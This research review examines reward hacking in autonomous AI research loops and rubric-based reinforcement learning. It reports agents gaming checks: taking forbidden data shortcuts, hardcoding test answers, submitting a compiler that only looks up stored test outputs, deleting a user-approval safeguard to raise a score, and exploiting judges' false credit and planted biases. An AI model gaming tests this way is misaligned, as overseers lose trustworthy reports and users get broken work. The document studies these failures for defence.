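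Half of these runs included a rule against such shortcuts. The average rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell far more than the other models' rates, from 62.2% to 37.8%, so the notice may well partly explain Codex's behavior in the Quran study. Some of the cases without the rule are debatable, since an agent told only to lower the error on the public data could reasonably use a customer's history, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the runs with the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of the shortcut in about a third of its reward-hacking runs, but submitted the result anyway.

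Prasad and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about small samples. In a pilot on another benchmark, cheating fell from two runs in three to none when they asked the agent to log its experiments. Every run in the main experiment had a logging instruction, yet the agent took the shortcut in more than half of them.

### When the honest route runs out

In the same pilot, the researchers ran Karpathy's original task with five agents and saw no clear cheating. They still saw none after telling the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results and setting targets that no agent could reach. They credit the strict, clear instructions, but also note that an agent tuning a training script can keep making small legitimate changes forever. In the Codex runs on the Quran data, such changes were limited. By about the thirteenth experiment, most of the remaining error came from noise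 in particular transcripts, and memorising them was the easiest way to lower the score further.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found a similar pattern. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in a folder where the agent could read and edit the tests. Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. In one of these, any pair of numbers with a certain property is correct, but for one input the test accepts only 20250126 and 1, so an agent is very unlikely to pass it honestly.

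| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Partial solutions that exploit patterns in the tests, sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 flawed problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

The last row is only four, three and two problems, so the agents' order in it means little, but the jump from the first row is large for all three. The middle row describes programs that, for example, solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for everything else. A May 2026 revision added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant trend over time across all models, but a decline among successive Anthropic reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models solve more of these problems honestly, so they may now be gaming harder tasks that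 the benchmark doesn't contain.

This suggests that agents mostly game a score when honest progress is impossible or takes a lot of effort. But agents also took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on BAITBENCH's customer task, which contained a real signal they could have learned. The shortcut in that task was easier and more rewarding than the honest method.

EvilGenie's contest programs are short, and a language model reading them caught nearly all the gaming. Gaming is harder to catch in larger projects. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can locate the hacks in automated research, and finds that current agents don't do this well enough.

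### Programs that pass every test and don't work

Deliberate cheating may not even be the main problem. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to write 30 substantial programs from scratch, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test would do both in a single query. The written specification asks for such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. The measure is the difference in pass rates:

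$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly all agents reached close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower, whichever of three search methods controlled its loop. One of those methods, autoresearch's rule of keeping the best version so far, gave the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates with Codex but did better than a branching search with OpenCode, an open-source agent. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

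The most extreme case was a C compiler written by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop discarded the real compiler because its selection rule favored the higher score on the visible tests.

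Such exploits were rare. Much more often, features worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count these failures as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A weaker programmer with good intentions would produce the same gap between visible and hidden results, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The distinction makes little difference to someone relying on the score, since a database that passed every visible test could still fail most of the hidden ones.

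Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed it for several other programs. More tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but had no reason to, and they can't supply an ability the agent lacks.

Giving agents more rounds often made the score a worse guide to the real goal. In an earlier study that the paper reprints, agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, with the real goal of training whole models faster. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the visible speed test but none in real training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. But this isn't inevitable. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote an agent's own program and selected versions by their grades. On 38 test cases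 of a kind not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later version and 32% for one later still. The rate for an agent designed by humans was 39%. The grades didn't measure reward hacking, and the paper's results don't show which of the rewrites reduced it.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report on more than 220 experiments with Amazon's book recommendations. One of their two systems sorts millions of books into a hierarchy. Each book gets a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code form a broad cluster, books that also have the same second code form a smaller one, and so on. The score is called weighted coherence:

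$$\text{coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first three levels.

The agent found that it could raise coherence by increasing the number of available codes. More codes mean smaller clusters, and the books in a small cluster tend to be more alike. With enough codes, many of the deeper clusters held only one book each, which made them useless for browsing. In response, the team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. By then they had three criteria: coherence, genre purity (roughly, whether a cluster keeps to one genre) and the size of the median cluster. Over 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no version met all three. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict is structural, meaning that tuning would not remove it.

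The shrinking clusters are a clear case of metric gaming, because the score rose while the hierarchy got worse. The agent didn't need to be cunning to find this exploit, since the number of codes was a setting it was supposed to adjust, and a random search would probably have found it too.

The failure to meet all three criteria looks more like a real conflict between aims. Smaller clusters are more coherent and larger ones are more useful, so at some point one has to give way to the other. But 15 unsuccessful runs can't prove that the particular targets were out of reach. The agent was still optimising a single number, with the other criteria as side conditions. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, point out that a keep-or-revert rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, which never accepts a temporary loss on the way to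 something better. The limit also depended on the data. Coherence rose from 0.633 to 0.735 when a human told the agent to combine customers' behaviour with the books' content. A better test would fix the minimum cluster size at several values and find the highest coherence possible at each. If the targets still lay beyond that curve, somebody would have to choose between them, and no redesign of the score would help. (In the end, the team designed a separate processing step outside the model.)

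The paper reports that coherence roughly doubled, from 0.348 for the hand-tuned baseline to 0.735. It lists a larger set of codes among the changes that produced the early gains, so some of the increase may come from this trick, which the team later restricted.

In both systems, the agent could not edit the evaluator. This prevents tampering, but the agent can still find outputs that score well without being useful to anyone. The paper's own account of the clusters contradicts its claim that the agent therefore "cannot inflate its own score by gaming the metric". Amazon's other system optimised only how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. The paper says this system could not have the same problem because it had a single measure, but it would be safer to say that nobody could have seen the problem without a second measure to compare with the first.

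### What nobody measured, the loop deleted

Langfuse's experiment is the closest of these to Lehmann's landing pages, because its agent also edited a skill. The skill tells a coding agent how to move prompts, the instructions that a program sends to a language model, out of the program's code and into Langfuse's own software. As described in Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill*, each version ran on six sample projects and received this score:

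$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{correctness} + 0.3 \times \text{completeness} + 0.2 \times \text{efficiency}$$

A program scored correctness with about half a dozen checks on the result, such as whether the old prompt was gone from the code and whether the new one had the right label. Completeness was the share of prompts moved, and efficiency rewarded finishing in fewer steps. Over 14 experiments, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824.

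Some of this was real progress. The agent kept using single curly brackets where Langfuse needs double ones, and adding a prominent warning to the skill raised the score. Another edit made the agent list every prompt before changing any code. On a project with twelve prompts in nine files, scores went from erratic to consistently above 0.88.

The largest gain came from an experiment that Langfuse regards as harmful. The original skill presented a plan and waited for the user's approval, but the loop had no user, so the agent waited forever and failed. The loop then deleted the approval step, which was the skill's main safeguard for real users, and switched to a cruder way of uploading prompts that suited the test environment. Correctness on three of the six projects rose from 0 to 1. If the projects count equally, that adds 0.25 to the score, about half of the total improvement.

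The loop also deleted an instruction to check the current documentation, which saved steps but would cause errors as soon as the software changed. It removed two sections, one on text shared between several prompts and one on linking prompts to usage records, because none of the six projects needed them. SpecBench has a similar example on a much larger scale, in which an AI model developed a 186,000-line compiler against a respected collection of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. The compiler failed on hidden tests mainly because it accepted invalid code.

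Langfuse sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so the lesson that evaluation needs more care suits its business. But it published the original and changed versions of the skill, so readers can check the deletions themselves. Its staff copied a few of the changes into the real skill and discarded the rest.

Lehmann argues for yes/no checks because they vary less than ratings, but these experiments had very little of that variation to remove. The Quran score, Amazon's coherence score and SpecBench's pass rates all came from fixed procedures, and a program answered Langfuse's yes/no correctness checks. An exact score removes the noise behind regressional Goodhart, but the agents here raised their scores by other means. A shorter list of checks would not have helped Langfuse either. Two more checks, one for each deleted section, would probably have kept both in place.

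## How do models learn to game a list of yes/no criteria?

Langfuse's loop deleted instructions that no check covered. Researchers have studied this kind of loss most closely in reinforcement learning, where developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. A judge reads each answer and gives a yes/no verdict on every criterion, and a weighted sum turns the verdicts into a reward:

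$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third earns 0.7. With equal weights, $R$ is simply Lehmann's pass rate. (Some rubrics also list faults, such as being too wordy, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them.)

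The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often 16, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Scoring with a list of yes/no criteria can go wrong in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, which is called *false credit*. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly while the list omits something that matters, so a worse answer can score higher. A better judge helps with false credit but doesn't fix an incomplete list.

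In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. To find false credit, they had stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers. To find omissions, they had strong judges compare answers, first with the rubric and then without it.

### False credit under a weak and a strong judge

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with about 26 criteria per question in a sample of 500. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is much cheaper, which is partly why such judges are common in practice.

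The reference judges were a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions kept out of training and picked out the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

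| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts wrongly given as "met" before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

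The high starting rates are not themselves a sign of gaming. The untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight, so if a judge wrongly gives "met" in 10% of its verdicts, roughly a third of the credit it gives is already false. The rise matters more. Some of it may reflect genuine improvement running out, which leaves false credit as a larger share of new credit. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so the model must have been earning more and more false credit.

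Even under the weak judge, the model improved at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar curve, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and ending at 0.277. The model trained under the strong judge ended at 0.316. (The paper reports the loss after the peak as 25% of the gain, but its scores give about 19%.) Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, the science score fell much more steeply, dropping 22 points from its peak.

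Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the judges' agreement with medical experts using macro-F1, on which 100 is perfect. The weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, a gap of only four points. However, the experts had marked ordinary answers from older models, not answers from a model trained to raise the judge's scores. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong training judge, so some of the false credit counted against that judge may have been the panel's mistake.

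The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it didn't help in deciding when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which may not be available for a commercial model.

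When the untrained model saw the medical rubric in the same test, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the best score that training under the weak judge achieved without the rubric. These rubrics contain much of the answer, so this is not a fair comparison of methods. But the result matters for loops that edit instructions, because it suggests why the agent in Lehmann's run progressed so quickly by copying the checks into the skill.

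### Credit for half an answer, or for none

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of false credit, and a language model described the judge's mistake in each. The mistakes fell into three kinds. The last column illustrates them with made-up answers for a criterion from the medical rubrics. That criterion requires the answer to state that the volume of plasma (the liquid part of the blood) increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood.

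| Kind of false credit | Share of cases | The judge's mistake | An answer that might receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 36.0% | Accepts part of a requirement that has several parts | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass. (Nothing about dilution.) |
| Implied | 34.6% | Credits a point that the answer never makes | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless. |
| Imprecise | 29.4% | Accepts a related claim, or anything on the right topic | The amount of blood in the body increases during pregnancy. |

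The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training. The model seems to have learned to trigger the same mistakes more often, and not to have discovered new ones. (The model that described the mistakes had instructions to leave out all subject matter and name only the logical structure, which may make them look more alike than they were.)

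In 32.9% of all cases, the requirement had two parts and the answer met only one. A designer can prevent most of these cases by splitting the criterion into two checks, though this makes the list longer. Splitting doesn't help when the judge infers something the answer never states.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied the extreme case, which they call vacuous credit, where the judge marks a criterion as met even though the required content is missing altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says that guidelines differ between regions, but it doesn't ask anything or give a schedule. The judge still marks the criterion as met.

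To find out how much such verdicts depend on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything the criterion required and kept the generic statements, and the other removed the generic statements and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers without the required content and 93.1% of those without the generic statements. For GPT-5.4-mini, a newer judge, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore lowered the share of answers that received credit by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did.

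These figures probably overstate how bad the judges are on ordinary text. The answers came from training, so some may already have had false credit, and deleting content from those would change little. But answers from training are the ones that matter to a designer, because the judge has to score them.

False credit can also make training discourage the right behaviour, because GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average. Suppose one answer in a group of four asks where the patient lives and scores 0.6 overall. The other three don't ask and deserve 0.5. The average is 0.525, so training makes asking more likely. If the criterion for asking carries 30% of the weight and the judge wrongly awards it to the other three, they score 0.8, the average rises to 0.75, and training makes asking less likely.

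One possible remedy is to rewrite the criteria during training, as Fan and Yoon's method does. For example, it replaces a requirement to consider the patient's location with a requirement to ask for it. It also makes the judge check separately that the required content is present and supported. Together with other changes, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions to 13.02, compared with 10.56 for ordinary training and 8.83 for no training. But when they retrained the model from the start with the finished rubric and kept it fixed, the score was only 9.04. Clearer wording in a fixed list therefore did little on its own, although each figure comes from a single training run.

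### Which weaknesses does a model find first?

Judges have many biases at once, and it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias of their own. Their setup, called CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

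$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if not. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model learns from the sum, while the researchers can track the two parts separately. In effect, the planted bias is one more yes/no check, unrelated to quality.

They tried four features: particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed three-part layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model began to exploit the bonus.

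| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio over the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if half of the successful answers and a third of the unsuccessful ones have it, the odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

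Hacking generally began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the model produces the feature and collects the bonus more often. This is plausible, but six runs can't rule out the simpler explanation that models find common features sooner than rare ones. The researchers themselves suspect that rarity explains why two combinations produced no hacking.

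After that, exploitation seemed to spread faster when the feature was easier to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the particular words every time, the blessing phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the three-part layout only 66% of the time. The easy features spread to at least another 40% of answers within 100 steps. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. But only one of the four features was hard, so this is a single comparison.

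Some of the damage was severe. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, but the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. This kind of harm might not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias.

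If the odds-ratio explanation is right, the biases that models find first are also the hardest for a person to notice, because they look like part of a good answer. Real judges are biased too, even when they grade one criterion at a time. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4B, a small Google model, overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. This self-preference is a reason not to let the same model write and judge answers in an unattended loop.

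Replacing the judge with a program does not entirely remove the problem, because programs also accept some wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit such errors more when the same shortcut worked on many questions. Rubrics contain many shortcuts of this kind. For example, many medical rubrics require the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and one stock sentence can meet that criterion in all of them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the model went from meeting 25.6% of such safety criteria to meeting 60.4%, the largest increase for any type of criterion.

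### When the verdicts are right and the answers get worse

A judge that gives credit for a stock sentence about seeing a doctor has not made a mistake, because the sentence does meet its criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' second finding is about this kind of credit. They compared medical answers from the model trained under the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

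The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges were not entirely neutral. They had instructions to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong, which nearly describes the failure the researchers expected. No doctors or patients compared the answers, either. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss. A better training judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one, compared with 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

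Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics by sorting nearly 13,000 criteria. They found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding faults or being correct. People and models write rubrics this way because it is easier to list the facts a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead.

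Under a weighted sum, such a rubric rewards longer answers. If an extra sentence has a one-in-five chance of meeting a criterion worth 4% of the weight, about the average for a list of 26, adding it raises the expected score by 0.8 points out of 100. A false sentence loses points only if a criterion forbids the error. A yes/no check that the answer contains no incorrect statements fails at the first error, so later errors lose no more points on that check. The untrained model already failed 64% of the correctness criteria by weight, so in many cases it had no correctness points left to lose.

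The model behaved as this reasoning predicts. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Its success on criteria that reward inclusion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria that penalise faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When it met more inclusion criteria on a question, its answer tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not test whether changing the rubrics would change the answers.

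*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that judges don't favor long answers simply for their length. Two families of models wrote answers averaging about 230 and 520 characters, and judges using a rubric gave them almost the same scores, 0.875 and 0.868. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more criteria. Some evaluations now correct for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of HealthBench Hard that deducts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, so they lose about 16 points.

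The harm depends heavily on what the criteria require. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics lowered a score for the appropriateness of answers by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, naming an item on the list earned about a third as much credit as adding real substance. In science it earned no detectable credit, because naming a derivation does not meet a criterion that requires one. Even in science, the rubrics gave credit for correct material that nobody had requested, so answers could still become padded.

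### Adding the missing checks

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues had not, training the same Qwen model on the same medical questions with a different judge. After ordinary training on the weighted sum, the average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer only 3.1% of the time. When one user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it, the model answered, signed off with good wishes, and then started again under a new heading. It recommended the same antihistamine in four separate lists before the printed example breaks off.

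The imbalance in the weights does not seem to be the whole cause. When Ryu and colleagues put heavier weights on the criteria that penalise faults, the trained model's win rate rose only to 8.5%, and its answers stayed just as long. They also tried adding the two checks that seemed to be missing, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. With these checks, the win rate was 4.3%.

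Applying the same two checks to each sentence separately raised the win rate to 44.0%, and a more careful way of deciding which sentences were necessary raised it to 68.0%, with answers of about 3,500 characters. A padded answer fails a check on the whole text only once, however much padding it contains, but when the judge checks each sentence, every useless one lowers the score. The improvement may not be due entirely to checking each sentence, because the new formula also gave these verdicts far more influence on the reward than two extra items on a long list would have.

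All of these verdicts were yes/no, in both the versions that failed and those that worked, so the yes/no form alone doesn't stop gaming. Gaming also depends on what the checks apply to, what they leave out, and how easily the judge gives false credit.

Lehmann's landing-page list is better than the medical rubrics in one respect. Two of its five checks penalise something, and one, the 150-word limit, rules out padding. The medical results suggest that this limit was worth having, even though Lehmann warns against narrow limits.

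## How many criteria are best?

An incomplete rubric can make answers worse even when every verdict is correct, as happened with the medical rubrics. This is a reason to add criteria, but Lehmann advises stopping at six. The dangers of having too few criteria or too many are easiest to see by comparing a loop with one check to a loop with thirty.

### One check

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the first case as an employer who can measure only some parts of a worker's job. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

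In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount $\alpha$ for each unit of measured result. Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the worker does not mind risk. The best rate of pay is then

$$\alpha = b_1 - b_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $c_{12}$ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder for the worker, and $c_{22}$ is how much effort on the unmeasured task makes further effort on that same task harder. If the tasks don't affect each other, $c_{12}$ is zero and the employer should pay the full value $b_1$. If they compete for the same hours, the rate should be lower, and may be zero or negative. If effort on one makes the other easier, the rate should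 be above $b_1$.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that, in an extreme case, a homeowner should pay a builder no bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and every hour on one task is an hour less for the other. For example, suppose the builder will work ten hours for the fixed wage, and the value of the job is the hours spent on detail times the hours spent on keeping to schedule. The homeowner can ask for five hours of each, which gives a value of 25. A bonus might get the builder to work 14 hours, but all 14 would go into the schedule, so the job would be worth nothing.

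A landing-page loop might check only whether the headline contains a specific number. A language model doesn't get tired or need paying, but the headline fits perhaps ten words and the loop can run perhaps a hundred rounds overnight, so the parts of the page still compete. A model with instructions to write a good page, and no score, is like the builder on a fixed wage: it will usually give some attention to everything. Adding the single check could therefore be worse than not running the loop, unless the tasks help each other. For example, if the agent has to find out what the product does to get a true number, the rest of the page may improve too.

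Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the rest. For a landing page, this would mean using the loop to improve loading time and leaving the text to a writer whose work isn't scored.

### How far the omitted qualities can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser that pushes a fixed proxy as high as possible. A person cares about $L$ features of the world and prefers more of each, but the proxy covers only $J$ of them. The features draw on a limited resource, so past some point one can rise only if another falls.

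If this process settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted feature further, use the freed resource to raise a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

The paper's own example is a system that recommends content, with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four features, and their squares can total at most 100. The same formulas work for a landing page with, say, a specific headline, clear text, accurate claims and a convincing tone. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, the headline starts at 1 and the other three start at 5. The page is then worth 16, and it uses 76 of the 100 units available.

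If the score covers only the headline, the loop first uses the spare 24 units to raise the headline to 5. Nothing else changes, and the page is worth 20, the best possible total. After that, each gain in the headline shrinks the other features. If they shrink equally, the page is worth less than it was at the start once the headline passes about 9.2, and its final value is 10. The table shows the final value for different numbers of scored features.

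| Features in the score | Final value of the page (starting value 16) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

With three features out of four, the page still ends up better than it started, but only because the omitted feature can't fall below zero. Suppose that feature is accuracy and it can fall to −15, because false claims lead to refunds and lawsuits. If every cut in accuracy frees a little more room for the rest, the final value is only a little over 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that leaving out even one feature eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, if that feature can fall far enough and a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each feature brings diminishing returns.

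The result depends on the optimiser reaching the end, but a loop of a hundred rounds may well stop near the top of the curve. It also depends on scarcity, which Lehmann's 150-word limit creates. The limit prevents padding, but it also makes every sentence that no check requires a candidate for deletion. Langfuse's loop deleted such text just to save steps.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first holds the omitted features fixed while the proxy rises. The second regularly changes the proxy to the features that would add the most value per unit of resource at that moment. In the landing-page example, the headline at first adds five times as much per unit as any other feature, so a single check on the headline is the right choice until the headline reaches 5. This second remedy assumes that the optimiser never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the only safe choice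 is to switch the optimiser off immediately. With both remedies together, a proxy of two features at a time is enough to reach the best possible state. A very short list can therefore work if somebody keeps revising it and something protects everything else, but an overnight loop with a fixed list has neither safeguard.

### Thirty checks

Lehmann's warning about longer lists seems at first to be simple probability, because each criterion is one more thing that could have a loophole. Suppose every criterion independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly passable, which means that the agent can find a way to pass it without meeting the requirement. The chance that a list of $K$ criteria has at least one loophole is $1 - 0.95^K$. But under a simple pass rate, each loophole is worth only $100/K$ points, so the expected false credit is

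$$K \times 0.05 \times \frac{100}{K} = 5 \text{ points}$$

for a list of any length.

| | 5 criteria | 30 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one loophole | 23% | 79% |
| Points gained from each loophole | 20 | 3.3 |
| Expected false credit | 5 points | 5 points |
| Chance of 20 or more points of false credit | 23% | 0.3% |

A longer list has more loopholes, but each one gives proportionally less false credit. If the worry is a large amount of false credit, the longer list is safer here, because getting that much would take six loopholes instead of one.

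This depends heavily on the loopholes being independent. Let $p$ be the chance of a loophole and $\rho$ the correlation between any two criteria, so that $\rho = 0$ means independence and $\rho = 1$ means that either all the criteria have a loophole or none do. The standard deviation of the false credit, in points, is

$$100\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)}$$

With $p$ = 5% and no correlation, this is 9.7 points for five criteria and 4.0 for thirty. With $\rho = 1$, it is 21.8 points for both. This second case occurs, for example, when a judge passes every criterion on any page that contains an instruction to do so, which lets one trick earn all 100 points however many criteria there are.

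The same formula applies to a judge that errs at random on one verdict in twenty. Independent errors average out over a long list of criteria, so luck has less effect on which version scores highest and is kept by the agent. This doesn't happen with errors common to many criteria.

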